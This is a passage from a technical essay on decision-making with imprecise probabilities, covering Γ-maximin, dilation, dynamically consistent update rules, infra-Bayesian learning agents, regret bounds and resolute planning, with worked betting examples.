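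### Which change the rule recommends

If a fair coin decides whether a Γ-maximin agent is offered A or B, the agent has a motive to change itself that it lacks when it is offered both bets in turn. Unchanged, it will refuse whichever bet it is offered. Its rule therefore requires it to pay any price below 2.5 dollars for a device that makes it accept either bet, if the only alternative is to stay as it is. Either a binding plan or adopting 0.5 as its probability of rain would have this effect.

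Γ-maximin is much more restrictive about priors than E-admissibility. It rules out adopting 0.2 or 0.7, because accepting only A, or only B, can be worth less than the 0 the agent gets by staying imprecise. The agent must adopt a prior between 0.4 and 0.6, and at either endpoint it must also break ties in favour of accepting.

A plan and a prior are no longer interchangeable once the agent must make other decisions about the same weather. If a second bookmaker is certain to offer Bet A after the coin has decided the first offer, the agent can still secure 2.5 dollars by accepting the bet the coin selects and refusing the second bookmaker. If it had adopted a prior of 0.5, it would also accept the second bookmaker's bet, and its policy would be worth −2.5 dollars when the probability of rain is 0.8.

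The least favorable prior for the longer menu is 0.6. At that credence, A is worth exactly 0, so an agent that adopted it could accept A every time or refuse it every time. Accepting every time is worth −2.5 if the probability of rain is 0.8, and refusing every time is worth −3.75 if it is 0.1. To copy the policy, the agent would have to accept A from the first bookmaker and refuse the identical bet from the second, which a credence of 0.6 allows but gives it no reason to do.

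## Why worst-case agents abandon their own plans, and update rules that prevent it

A Γ-maximin agent that waits for an offer or for evidence can do worse, by its own standard, than one that plans ahead. Evidence often narrows a range of probabilities, but under prior-by-prior updating it can also widen the range, sometimes whatever the evidence turns out to be. An agent that foresees this widening, called dilation, can predict that it will abandon the plan it now judges best, which gives it a motive to change itself. Economists have proposed several new update rules that remove this motive, and most of them leave the agent with a credal set.

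### Two fair tosses

Grünwald and Halpern illustrate dilation with an example from Walley. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss has an even chance of landing heads, but the second may depend on the first in any way, so the two might always match, always differ or be unrelated. Let q be the probability that the second toss lands heads if the first did. The second toss is fair overall, so the probability that it lands heads after tails is 1 − q. The credal set has one member for each q from 0 to 1.

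Before the first toss, every member of the agent's credal set gives heads on the second toss a probability of exactly 1/2. Afterwards, each member's probability is q or 1 − q, depending on how the first toss landed, and either way the values range from 0 to 1 across the set.

Suppose the agent can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays 1 dollar if the second toss lands heads, and that it will decide after seeing the first toss. Apart from randomized ones, it has four plans, with these expected values in dollars:

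| Plan | Expected value | At q = 0 | At q = 0.5 | At q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy after either result | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Buy only after heads | 0.5q − 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Buy only after tails | 0.3 − 0.5q | 0.3 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Γ-maximin selects the first plan, and randomizing cannot improve on it. But after the first toss lands heads, buying is worth q − 0.4, which may be as low as −0.4. After tails, it is worth 0.6 − q, which has the same minimum. Refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses after either result. An agent that foresees this expects to earn nothing. Γ-maximin therefore requires it to pay any price below 10 cents either to be bound to its plan or to avoid seeing the first toss before it decides.

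The ticket is a small version of Bets A and B. After heads it is worth 1/25 as much as Bet B, and after tails 1/25 as much as Bet A, with q in place of the probability of rain. The first toss corresponds to the coin that decided which bet the bookmaker would offer. As in that case, adopting a suitable prior would solve the problem, since an agent with any q strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 buys after either result. Unlike in that case, the agent could also earn its 10 cents by not looking.

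### A bookmaker who chooses early or late

Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of mind by comparing two versions of their game against a bookmaker. In one game, the bookmaker must pick a member of the credal set before the first toss. Any q that makes the ticket a bad buy after heads makes it a good buy after tails, so the agent does best to buy after either result. In the other game, the bookmaker picks after seeing the first toss, and can choose q = 0 after heads and q = 1 after tails. The ticket then always loses, so the agent does best to refuse it.

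Planning by Γ-maximin is the right strategy in the first game, while in the second it is right to update each prior separately and then apply Γ-maximin. Grünwald and Halpern conclude that there is no real inconsistency, because an agent that keeps track of which game it is playing will make the same choice before and after the toss.

That is true of the games, but it does not justify refusing the ticket. As Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge, most agents face no bookmaker. If the agent merely doesn't know how the two tosses are connected, and seeing the first toss does not change the connection, its situation resembles the first game. By refusing, it guards against a second toss that lands tails whatever the first toss shows. Such a toss would not be fair, and the agent was certain that the second toss was fair.

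The agent could keep to its plan by ignoring the first toss. Grünwald and Halpern prove that at least one best plan ignores the evidence if, for every probability the credal set allows for the outcome, some member of the set gives the outcome that probability and makes the outcome independent of the evidence. Here the member with q = 0.5 is enough to meet this condition.

But ignoring evidence is not a general remedy, as their version of the Monty Hall problem shows. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks the first door, the host opens one of the others to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door for a small fee. The contestant does not know how the host chooses when both of the other doors hide goats. The best plan is always to switch. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened sees no benefit in switching, so they keep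 the first door to save the fee. A contestant who updates prior by prior and applies Γ-maximin switches slightly less than half the time.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

An agent with one prior never has a reason to pay for ignorance of this kind. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for free evidence, meaning evidence that changes neither the agent's options nor the value of their outcomes. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible pieces of evidence, and let Eₚ(a | Eₖ) be the expected utility of option a after learning Eₖ. Good's theorem is that

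Σ p(Eₖ) · maxₐ Eₚ(a | Eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σ p(Eₖ) · Eₚ(a | Eₖ).

The left side is the value of looking first and then taking the best option in each case, and the right side is the value of choosing one option for all cases. An agent certain that the tosses match, for example, would look and then buy only after heads, which raises its expected gain from 10 cents to 30.

The theorem holds for each member of a credal set, but it doesn't follow that an imprecise agent should always look. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain why by treating the set as a committee. Each member would want to see the first toss if they could then decide alone. But the whole committee will decide, and under Γ-maximin it will refuse the ticket whatever the toss shows. Every member can predict this, so they all agree to pay not to see the toss.

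Maximality permits both buying and refusing after the toss. Bradley and Steele therefore give looking a set of values under each member, made up of the expected values of the permitted picks. Maximality forbids looking only if, under every member, even the highest of these values is below the value of not looking. That cannot happen, because the permitted picks always include the ones that are best under that member, and by Good's theorem those are worth at least as much as not looking. So maximality always permits looking, and so does E-admissibility.

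By this method, an agent that follows maximality may also be permitted to pay up to 30 cents to avoid seeing the first toss, although the ticket is worth only 10 cents. If q is 1, an agent that looks might then buy only after tails, which would lose it 20 cents on average. Paying 30 cents not to look and then buying the ticket would also lose it 20 cents on average, so it is no worse.

Bradley and Steele consider this tolerable. They hold that a rule must never require an agent to avoid free evidence, but that any plausible rule for credal sets will sometimes permit the agent to avoid it. Γ-maximin fails their test because it ranks all options but violates the independence axiom, under which a preference between two options should survive mixing each with the same third option. After heads, the agent prefers refusing to buying. But before it learns the result, if it will buy after tails either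 way, it prefers to buy after heads too, because the lowest value of that plan is 0.1, compared with −0.2 for refusing after heads. Maximality instead leaves some pairs of options unranked.

The reassurance depends on the agent having no definite forecast of what it will pick. Suppose it will toss a coin of its own whenever its rule leaves a choice open. Looking at the evidence is then worth 5 cents under every member of its credal set, and not looking is worth 10, so under maximality too it must pay any price below 5 cents to avoid the evidence. If instead it is sure that it will buy whenever its rule permits, it gains nothing by avoiding the evidence.

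The philosopher Roger White raised a related objection about belief rather than choice. He argued that an agent should defer to its better-informed future self. If deferring means matching that self's range of probabilities, then an agent that foresees dilation should already give the second toss a range from 0 to 1, even though it knows the toss is fair. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, rejects the demand for matching ranges and proposes two weaker principles of deference, which imprecise agents satisfy even when their probabilities will dilate. This is a reasonable defence of dilation as a change of opinion, but Molinari accepts that such agents may still pay to avoid free evidence.

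### Making the credal set larger

One repair is to make the agent's opinions before the evidence as imprecise as its later ones. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider formulated the condition for this in 2003 and called it rectangularity. A credal set is rectangular if it contains every probability function that combines one member's probabilities for the evidence with a second member's probabilities conditional on one result and a third member's probabilities conditional on a different result.

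The set for the two tosses is not rectangular. At q = 0 the second toss never lands heads after heads, and at q = 1 it never lands heads after tails. Combining the two gives a probability function on which the second toss never lands heads, which the original set excludes. Once the agent adds all such combinations, its probability of heads on the second toss runs from 0 to 1 before the first toss. The ticket's lowest value is then −0.4 from the start, so the agent never plans to buy it and has no plan that it could later abandon.

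Grünwald and Halpern prove that with a rectangular set, whatever Γ-maximin selects after the evidence is also a best plan beforehand. The converse also holds if every member of the set gives every possible observation a positive probability. They also report Epstein and Schneider's result that an agent whose preferences are dynamically consistent can be represented as following Γ-maximin with a rectangular set.

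Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the enlargement as adding experts to a board that advises on climate policy or an epidemic. The original experts stay, and the new ones may not widen the board's range of opinion about what the evidence will be or about what would follow from each piece of evidence. Adding as many experts as these conditions allow produces exactly the rectangular set. They note that following a single expert would also remove the inconsistency, but they see no objective procedure for choosing the best one.

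The repair makes the agent consistent, but it also makes the agent more imprecise and requires it to give up its knowledge that the second toss is fair. Judged by the original set, the repair gains the agent nothing here, since it refuses the ticket either way. The repair can also leave the agent worse off. If the ticket is on sale only before the first toss, the original agent buys it and gains 10 cents, while the agent with the enlarged set refuses. The original agent would then pay up to 10 cents to keep its set as it is. The enlargement also depends on what the agent expects to learn. If it won't see the first toss, its set needs no extra members, so merely learning that it will see that toss would change its opinion about the second.

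The agent could instead shrink its set to a single member, since a set with one member is always rectangular. In this example, no larger set can be rectangular and keep the second toss fair. Suppose the agent kept just q = 0.4 and q = 0.6. The first gives heads a probability of 0.4 after heads, and the second gives it 0.4 after tails. A rectangular set must also contain the prior that combines these two, which makes the overall probability of heads 0.4 rather than 0.5. To have both a rectangular set and a fair second toss, the agent therefore has to settle on a single q. This is the best argument for precision that dilation provides, but it works only if the agent must keep updating prior by prior.

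### Updating only some of the members

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) drops that assumption. Its agent keeps the original set of priors until the evidence arrives, and then conditions only some of those priors, chosen so that the agent's plan remains among the best options.

Their main example is a version of Ellsberg's urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. The agent's probability for red runs from 1/4 to 5/12. Before betting on black or red, it will learn whether the ball is yellow. A correct bet pays 1, and a yellow ball pays a fixed amount whichever bet the agent makes:

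| Payment for a yellow ball | Γ-maximin plan | Choice after prior-by-prior updating | Probabilities of black that Hanany and Klibanoff allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | Black | 1/2 to 4/7 |
| 1 | Red | Black | 4/9 to 1/2 |

Once the agent hears that the ball is not yellow, the two problems look identical. Prior-by-prior updating gives black a probability range of 4/9 to 4/7 in both, so the agent bets on black each time and abandons its plan in the second problem. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent keeps the priors that favour black in the first problem and those that favour red in the second.

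A single probability of 1/2 would permit the planned bet in both problems. To show that this is a coincidence, Hanany and Klibanoff add a hedge that pays 19/36 whether the ball is black or red. The plans stay the same, but carrying them out now requires a probability of black of at least 19/36 in the first problem and at most 17/36 in the second. No single updated probability, or set of them, can meet both requirements.

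For the ticket, the largest set that their method allows contains every q from 0.4 to 1 after a first toss of heads, and every q from 0 to 0.6 after tails. Either way, the probability of heads on the second toss is between 0.4 and 1, and the ticket's lowest value is 0, so the agent is indifferent between buying and refusing. A smaller set, such as one whose probabilities of heads run from 0.5 to 1, would make it strictly prefer buying. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no update rule of their general kind can always keep a strict preference for the plan strict after updating, or always preserve the ranking of all the options the agent turned down.

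This agent remains imprecise, earns the 10 cents and can look at the first toss. By Γ-maximin's standard, the new update rule is worth as much as being bound if the agent's only alternative is to stay as it is. But its beliefs after the toss now depend on what it planned to buy. If the ticket had paid on tails instead, the same first toss would have left it with probabilities of heads from 0 to 0.6. Hanany and Klibanoff accept this dependence as unavoidable once an agent's preferences about one event depend on what happens in others.

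This dependence becomes a problem when the agent meets an offer that its plan did not cover. Suppose the first toss lands heads and the bookmaker unexpectedly offers a second ticket on heads for 35 cents. With a range from 0.4 to 1, the agent buys it, because the lowest expected profit is 5 cents. With its full range, it would have refused. A matching purchase after tails justified dropping the low values of q, but nobody would have sold the second ticket after tails. A plan-dependent set is therefore safest for carrying out that plan and a poor guide to other decisions.

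### Counting the result that did not happen

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, study a family of rules that update preferences directly. As Pires describes it, an agent that has learned E compares two options by assigning both the same outcome h for the case in which E is false, then ranking the resulting options by its original preferences. The choice of h can change which option a Γ-maximin agent prefers, but it makes no difference for an expected utility maximizer.

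If h is what the agent's plan would have earned, the agent keeps to the plan. After heads, it adds to the value of each option what buying after tails would have contributed under the same q. Buying is then worth 0.5(q − 0.4) + 0.5(0.6 − q), which is 0.1 for every q. Refusing is worth 0.5(0.6 − q), which may be as low as −0.2, so the agent buys. It must remember how well it would have done under each member of the set after the result that did not occur, but it need not discard any member or settle on one. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that use credal sets, builds on the same idea.

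Gilboa and Schmeidler favoured a different h, the best possible prize. As Pires reports, they thought this suited a pessimist, who treats the arrival of E as a disappointment. This choice of h leads to maximum likelihood updating, in which the agent conditions only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability. Agents who update this way can still abandon their plans. In the two-toss case, every member gives heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2, so the agent drops none of them and refuses the ticket as before. In Hanany and Klibanoff's urn, the agent keeps only the member with the most red balls. Its probability of black is then exactly 4/9, so it bets on red in both problems and breaks its plan in the first.

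That agent ends up with one probability function and is still inconsistent. Suleymanov (2025), in *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating*, models agents that are precise at every stage but, in general, also violate dynamic consistency. They act on a best guess, but keep a set of plausible priors around it and choose a new best guess from that set when evidence arrives. Dynamic consistency therefore requires the later credences to come from the earlier ones by conditioning, not just that both be precise.

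*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill 2022) proposes a rule on which the agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and gives up those it is less confident in. Prior-by-prior and maximum likelihood updating are both special cases. Hill proposes the rule mainly because those two handle evidence badly when the agent starts from complete ignorance, not to keep agents to their plans.

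### Information aversion or sunk costs

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, reject the whole approach because of such difficulties. They argue that anyone who treats Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as aversion to information or sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs. They add that the "beliefs" in these models have little to do with what economists ordinarily mean by the word.

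No single repair avoids all of these problems. An agent that updates prior by prior and looks ahead will pay to avoid information. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent will not, but after it learns that the ball is not yellow, its choice between betting on black and betting on red still depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. The rectangular agent avoids both faults, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices. In the 120-ball urn, its probability of black would range from 7/27 to 3/7, although it knows that exactly a third of the balls are black.

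Hanany and Klibanoff defend consistency on the grounds that it ensures information never has negative value, and that an agent whose preferences connect different events should respect those connections after one of the events occurs. Whether this answers the charge about sunk costs depends on whether only what can still happen matters, which is also the question in Elga's case of Sally, who has already refused one bet when she is offered the other. If so, the payment for a yellow ball is irrelevant. But if an agent may also act as part of a plan whose risks offset one another, the payment explains why it bets as it does. I do not think the charge is decisive against an agent that chose the plan because its risks offset one another.

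 It is more serious against an agent that meets offers its plan never covered.

A Γ-maximin agent does not need a single prior for the decisions it can foresee. No policy has a higher minimum expected value than the agent's best plan, so by the agent's own standard, adopting a prior is never better than adopting an update rule that carries out that plan. Adopting a prior may be worse, because the agent might then accept later offers that its best plan refuses, as it did when a second bookmaker offered Bet A.

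## Infra-Bayesian agents and policies chosen before any evidence

A Γ-maximin agent can keep both its plan and its whole credal set if it continues to count what the plan would have earned had the evidence come out differently. Since 2020, the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have built infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents, around this idea. Kosoy credits the update rule to Gilboa and Schmeidler, and says the new part is combining it with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing the results.

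Infra-Bayesians use sets of probability distributions to address a problem with learning, which has little to do with betting. An ordinary Bayesian learner spreads probability over complete descriptions of the environment, and if none of them is true, its predictions may never improve. An introduction to the theory, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of a learner that is sure a coin has some fixed bias, when the tosses actually come out as one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. By the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next run.

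The essay argues that real agents are nearly always in this position. The world contains the agent itself and others at least as complex, and no agent can model all of that exactly. An agent that rewrites itself must therefore rely on an inexact model of itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. For example, a hypothesis might be that every second coin toss lands heads, with no constraint on the others. It corresponds to the set of all probability functions that fit this pattern, and an agent can benefit from the pattern without predicting the other tosses.

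A commenter on the essay doubts that complexity is always an obstacle. Suppose a learner must distinguish two functions of a network, one giving the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, the other the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are infeasible to compute in general, but a single query about a fully connected network is enough to tell them apart. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no class of hypotheses one could specify and learn would include an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it leaves open how much a hypothesis can omit and still be useful.

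### How the update works

Formally, a hypothesis is a set of pairs (m, b). Here m is a measure, which distributes weight over outcomes as a probability function does except that the weights need not add up to 1, and b is a constant amount of utility. If f(x) is the utility of an option in outcome x, let m(f) be the sum of f(x) over all outcomes, weighted by m. The value of the option is then

min over (m, b) in the set of [m(f) + b].

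If the weights in every m add up to 1 and every b is 0, the hypothesis is an ordinary credal set and this is the value that Γ-maximin uses. When the agent learns E, it changes each pair in two steps:

1. It removes from m all the weight on outcomes where E is false, and leaves the other weights as they are.
2. It adds to b the utility that its policy would have earned in the removed outcomes, weighted by m.

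The agent can then shift and rescale the values of all the pairs by the same amounts without changing any ranking. Prior-by-prior updating instead divides each member of the set by that member's own probability for E.

Both steps are necessary. Suppose one member assigned the evidence a probability of 0.5 and another assigned it 0.01. Prior-by-prior updating treats them equally, although the first assigned the evidence fifty times the probability. Removing weight without adjusting b would be worse. An option certain to yield 1 would count for 0.5 under the first member and 0.01 under the second, so the member with the lower probability for the evidence would tend to determine the minimum. If the agent's policy would also have yielded 1 without the evidence, b is 0.5 for the first member and 0.99 for the second, and the option is worth 1 under both.

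Take again the 40-cent ticket that pays a dollar if the second of two tosses lands heads, where q is the probability of a second head after a first. Suppose the first toss lands heads and the agent would have bought the ticket after tails. For each q, the measure now puts a weight of q/2 on a second head and (1 − q)/2 on a second tail, and the constant is ½(0.6 − q). Refusing scores only the constant, while buying adds ½(q − 0.4) to it:

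| q | Constant b | Score for buying | Score for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Buying has the higher minimum, so the agent keeps to its plan. (The theory scales utilities to lie between 0 and 1, which keeps b from being negative. Leaving the amounts in dollars doesn't affect the comparison.)

The infra-Bayesian agent also copes better with a surprise than Hanany and Klibanoff's agent. Theirs drops the low values of q to keep to its plan, and will then buy an unexpected second ticket on heads for 35 cents. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps every q from 0 to 1. Buying the second ticket would add ½(q − 0.35) to its score, which could lower the total from 0.1 to −0.075, so it declines.

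But the update cannot fix a bad policy. If the agent would have refused the ticket after tails, its constant after heads is 0 for every q. Buying could then score as little as −0.2, so the agent refuses. The same reasoning applies after tails, so an agent disposed to refuse both times would find each refusal correct given the other and earn nothing. To get the 10 cents, it has to compare whole policies before it sees the first toss.

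### Updateless agents and their stability

An agent is updateless if it chooses a complete policy based on the beliefs it had before seeing any evidence, and uses evidence only to find out which part of the policy to carry out. An infra-Bayesian agent that starts with its best policy behaves this way. It does update, but it scores each way of continuing by the value that the complete policy containing it had at the outset.

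Such an agent is already following the best policy, both before and after the first toss, so it has no motive to pay for a rewrite that matters only through its choices. Its rule does permit a free rewrite that leads to an equally good policy, so in Yudkowsky's terms the agent is reflectively consistent but may not be strictly stable.

The argument assumes that the agent's goals don't change. The constants are amounts of utility, so an agent whose goals changed would have to go back to its original set and calculate new ones. Two agents with the same opinions and evidence but different goals will therefore have different pairs after updating, which makes the pairs a poor record of what the evidence supports.

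The infra-Bayesian update also judges choices from the standpoint of the original set of credences. After a first head, an agent that conditions each member of the set separately thinks the purchase might lose 40 cents on average, and ignores the gain that it could have had only after tails. Kosoy accepts that one can ask why the earlier opinion should have authority over the later one, but points out that one can ask the same about Bayes's rule. If the earlier self can bind its later selves, it will want them to choose what it considers best. This requires them to update by conditioning if the agent is precise, and by the infra-Bayesian rule if it is imprecise.

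In other situations, Kosoy adds, the earlier self has reason to trust later reasoning over its own. An agent that can run computations may discover consequences of its beliefs that it had not worked out at the start, and its opinions may then change in ways that conditioning on observations would not produce. The agent should not be able to predict these changes, because if it knew which way its opinions would move, it would have moved them already. If the agent counts the result of each computation as evidence, the usual rule applies again. An agent can safely bind its later selves to its present plan if it expects only to observe more. If it expects to reason better, it has reason to leave them some freedom, including the freedom to reconsider its credal set.

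### The prior the agent already has

An infra-Bayesian agent is already partly precise. It normally has many hypotheses and an ordinary prior over them, with a weight wᵢ for each hypothesis Hᵢ. It values a policy π at

Σ wᵢ · (lowest expected utility of π under Hᵢ),

so it averages across hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one.

This can make the agent much more willing to bet than one with a single wide credal set. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about rain, one with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.3 and the other from 0.5 to 0.8. Bet A, which loses 10 dollars in rain and wins 15 otherwise, has an expected value of at least 7.5 dollars under the first hypothesis and at least −5 dollars under the second. The average of these two minimums is 1.25 dollars, so the agent accepts. A Γ-maximin agent with a single range from 0.1 to 0.8 would refuse. The two weighted hypotheses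 are mathematically equivalent to one credal set with a range from 0.3 to 0.55.

The prior also answers a common complaint about worst-case reasoning, that an agent might die of a stroke in the next minute whatever it does and so has no basis for choosing anything. If the agent gives 5% of its weight to a hypothesis on which every policy is equally disastrous, that hypothesis lowers every policy's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the agent instead used a single set that included the disaster, every policy would have the same worst-case value. Kosoy summarizes this by saying that the agent assumes the worst only about what it neither knows nor can learn.

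One might ask why an agent that finds exact probabilities unjustified inside a hypothesis should accept exact weights between hypotheses. Kosoy replies that the weights can be imprecise too. One can also read them as measuring how much the agent minds falling short under each hypothesis, with less weight on complicated hypotheses that take longer to learn. If a policy's weighted average shortfall across hypotheses is R, its shortfall under a hypothesis with a weight of 1% is at most 100R.

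To become fully precise, the agent would have to replace each set with a single probability function. Like any other rewrite, this gains nothing by the agent's own standard. Where the minimax theorem applies, some choice of functions will support its present policy, apart from the problem of ties. But for the hypothesis about every second toss, the agent would have to assign a probability to every possible sequence of the other tosses, which it used a set to avoid doing.

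### When the environment depends on the policy

The case for staying imprecise looks strongest when someone can predict the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a predictor, Omega, that poses one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. The agent can decline to bet or bet on its answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian called Bob assumes that the choice of question has nothing to do with the answers he would give, so he values each bet at 5 cents and accepts. But Omega knows the correct answers and predicts Bob's, and it poses a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get at least one of the two questions wrong three times in four, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

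The essay's infra-Bayesian, Ingrid, has a credal set that contains every way in which Omega's choice of question might depend on the true answers. For any pair of answers she might give, some prior in the set makes betting worth −47.5 cents, so she declines. If she adopted a single prior from the set, she would bet, because under every prior in the set, whichever question comes up, one of the two answers has at least a 50% chance of being right, and betting on it is worth at least 5 cents. Her own rule therefore forbids her to adopt one.

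Ingrid could do better by choosing her answers with a coin that Omega cannot predict. She would then win half the time and gain 5 cents a round on average. Kosoy and Appel deliberately do not assume such a coin. In their theory, a source of randomness is part of the environment, where it might be biased or open to inspection.

Bob could avoid his mistake and still be precise, by holding a precise opinion about how Omega's choice depends on his policy. If he assigns probability r to Omega posing a question he gets wrong whenever it can, and 1 − r to Omega picking without regard to his answers, betting is worth 0.05 − 0.525r, and he should decline once r exceeds about 10%. The essay objects that this commits Bob to an odd causal structure, in which the question depends on what he would answer. But the question does depend on that in this story, and infra-Bayesians themselves put effort into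 representing such dependence.

Kosoy and Appel use a device they call Nirvana, which gives an agent an enormous reward in any environment where it acts against the prediction. In Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis contains one environment in which Omega has predicted that the agent will take one box and another in which it has predicted two. The agent judges each choice by its lowest value across these environments, so it ignores the environment whose prediction that choice would falsify. It therefore compares taking one box when the opaque box is full with taking both when the opaque box is empty, and takes one. This works only for an agent that assumes the worst. If it adopted a prior over the two environments, it would try to falsify the likelier prediction to collect a reward that doesn't exist.

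The device is less reliable when a wrong prediction removes the chance to prove it wrong. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the driver predicts that the hitchhiker will pay afterwards, and the prediction is right 99% of the time. Death is worth 0, rescue with payment 0.4 and rescue without payment 0.5. Paying should score 0.396 and refusing 0.005. But if the driver expects a refusal, the hitchhiker is rescued only 1% of the time and so rarely gets to falsify the prediction by paying. If falsifying it is worth only 1, paying scores 0.01, barely better than refusing. Kosoy and Appel can represent the problem correctly by attaching outcomes directly to policies, but that form is harder to turn into a practical learning algorithm.

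Pettigrew and colleagues set such environments aside, so their argument that agents may adopt a prior does not cover these cases.

### What worst-case learners can guarantee

The stability of an updateless agent depends on its starting opinions, which may be bad ones. Regret bounds offer something that doesn't depend on a prior. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study a learner that acts T times and earns between 0 and 1 each time. Each hypothesis M gives every action a credal set for what will follow. On each round nature, meaning whatever settles the outcome, may use any distribution in the set for the chosen action and may take the whole history into account. If M is true, the learner's regret is

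T · V(M) − (expected total reward),

where V(M) is the most that an agent that knew M could be sure of earning per round, in expectation. This is a lower standard than the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it partly because, in some problems that last several steps, the regret measured by the higher standard grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Suppose the best guarantee from any true hypothesis is that some action earns at least 0.7 on average. A learner with low regret will then earn close to 0.7 per round or more, even in an adversarial environment. If the action really earns 0.8, the bound still guarantees only about 0.7. When several hypotheses are true, the learner must earn nearly the highest amount that any of them guarantees, so a vague true hypothesis doesn't weaken the guarantee if the class also contains a more specific true one. If no hypothesis in the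 class is true, there is no guarantee.

Appel and Kosoy work out which classes of hypotheses allow regret over T rounds to grow no faster than T to some fixed power below 1. In two important cases, they get regret proportional to √T, ignoring logarithms. The first is a class in which linear equations connect hypotheses to the probabilities of outcomes. The second covers tasks with finitely many states that restart after a fixed number of steps, for which the best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, regret of √T means an average shortfall per round of a tenth after 100 rounds and a hundredth after 10,000.

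Their algorithms may take impractically long to run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak 2026) gives one that achieves √T regret in polynomial time for a narrower class of problems, in which actions and outcomes are points in a ball and linear equations restrict the average outcome of each action. The method is easier to see in a simpler version, which has T^(2/3) regret. The learner keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible. It picks the action whose worst outcome within the guess is best, and repeats it for a while. If the average result falls outside the guess, the learner widens the guess to include it. Because the guess starts out narrow, the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but it assumes the worst outcomes that hypothesis allows. It needs to widen the guess only a few times, and in between it earns close to what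 the true hypothesis guarantees.

Small changes to this class make the problem intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over finitely many results), finding the best action is NP-hard even for an agent that already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case in which finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard. So representing ignorance by a set doesn't by itself make an agent's calculations feasible.

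These results don't rule out a precise agent that does equally well. If there are finitely many actions, outcomes, hypotheses and rounds, the minimax theorem implies that a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret is optimal under some single prior. That prior has to cover every way nature might react to every history, and the agent would still have to break ties correctly. An agent that could compute with such a prior might adopt it without doing any worse, but an agent with limited computing power would have good reason not to try.

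The bounds also do not show whether an agent should make an irreversible change to itself. They apply when a bad round cannot lower what the true hypothesis guarantees in later rounds, so the learner can experiment and recover from mistakes, whereas an agent that permanently adopts a bad prior cannot try another.

Worst-case learning can also increase regret. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports experiments in which one of the actions may be a trap. In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched or outperformed the Bayesian agents. When most worlds were risky and the Bayesian prior reflected this, the two kinds of agent behaved almost identically. In a relatively safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent had substantially higher regret. An agent with good evidence that its world is safe would have done better to use that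 evidence, either by adopting a prior or by giving the dangerous hypothesis less weight.

### Replacing the worst-case rule

The guarantees come from assuming the worst within each hypothesis, so Kosoy has asked whether another rule could provide them. Minimizing worst-case regret is not a real alternative, because it reduces to the worst-case rule if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility function. Kosoy tests other rules for learnability. A rule passes for a class of hypotheses if a sufficiently patient agent can choose a policy, without knowing which hypothesis is true, that does almost as well by that rule as the best policy for the true hypothesis.

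The worst-case rule passes for a broad class of environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes. So does any fixed weighting of an option's highest and lowest expected utility, the kind of rule the Optimist bettor used in the coin simulations. Rules that never rate a larger set below a smaller one it contains also seem to pass, but they amount to assuming that the environment will be favorable to the agent. A rule that adds the worst cases for two different rewards fails in general. E-admissibility and maximality are not candidates because they do not score each policy.

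Kosoy does not know whether any other continuous rules pass. If none do, learnability would be a new argument for the worst-case rule and its weighted variants. It would not be an argument for precision over imprecision, because all these rules reduce to maximizing expected utility when the credal set has a single member.

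## Keeping the credal set and committing to a plan

An agent that can make a plan and keep to it may avoid the losses its imprecision would cause without changing its beliefs, its decision rule or the way it learns. The economist Robert Strotz studied planning of this kind in the 1950s for people whose tastes change over time. Later work, notably by Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen, distinguished three ways to approach a series of decisions:

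- A myopic agent treats each decision as if it were the only one it would ever face.
- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and takes the first step that leads to the best predicted result. It works backwards from the last decision, a method called backward induction.
- A resolute agent chooses a plan and carries it out because it adopted it, even where a fresh choice would go otherwise.

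With a range of 0.1 to 0.8 for rain, the three approaches give these results for Bet A followed by Bet B:

| Agent | Under E-admissibility or maximality | Under Γ-maximin |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | May refuse both | Refuses both |
| Sophisticated | May refuse both, depending on its forecast | Accepts both |
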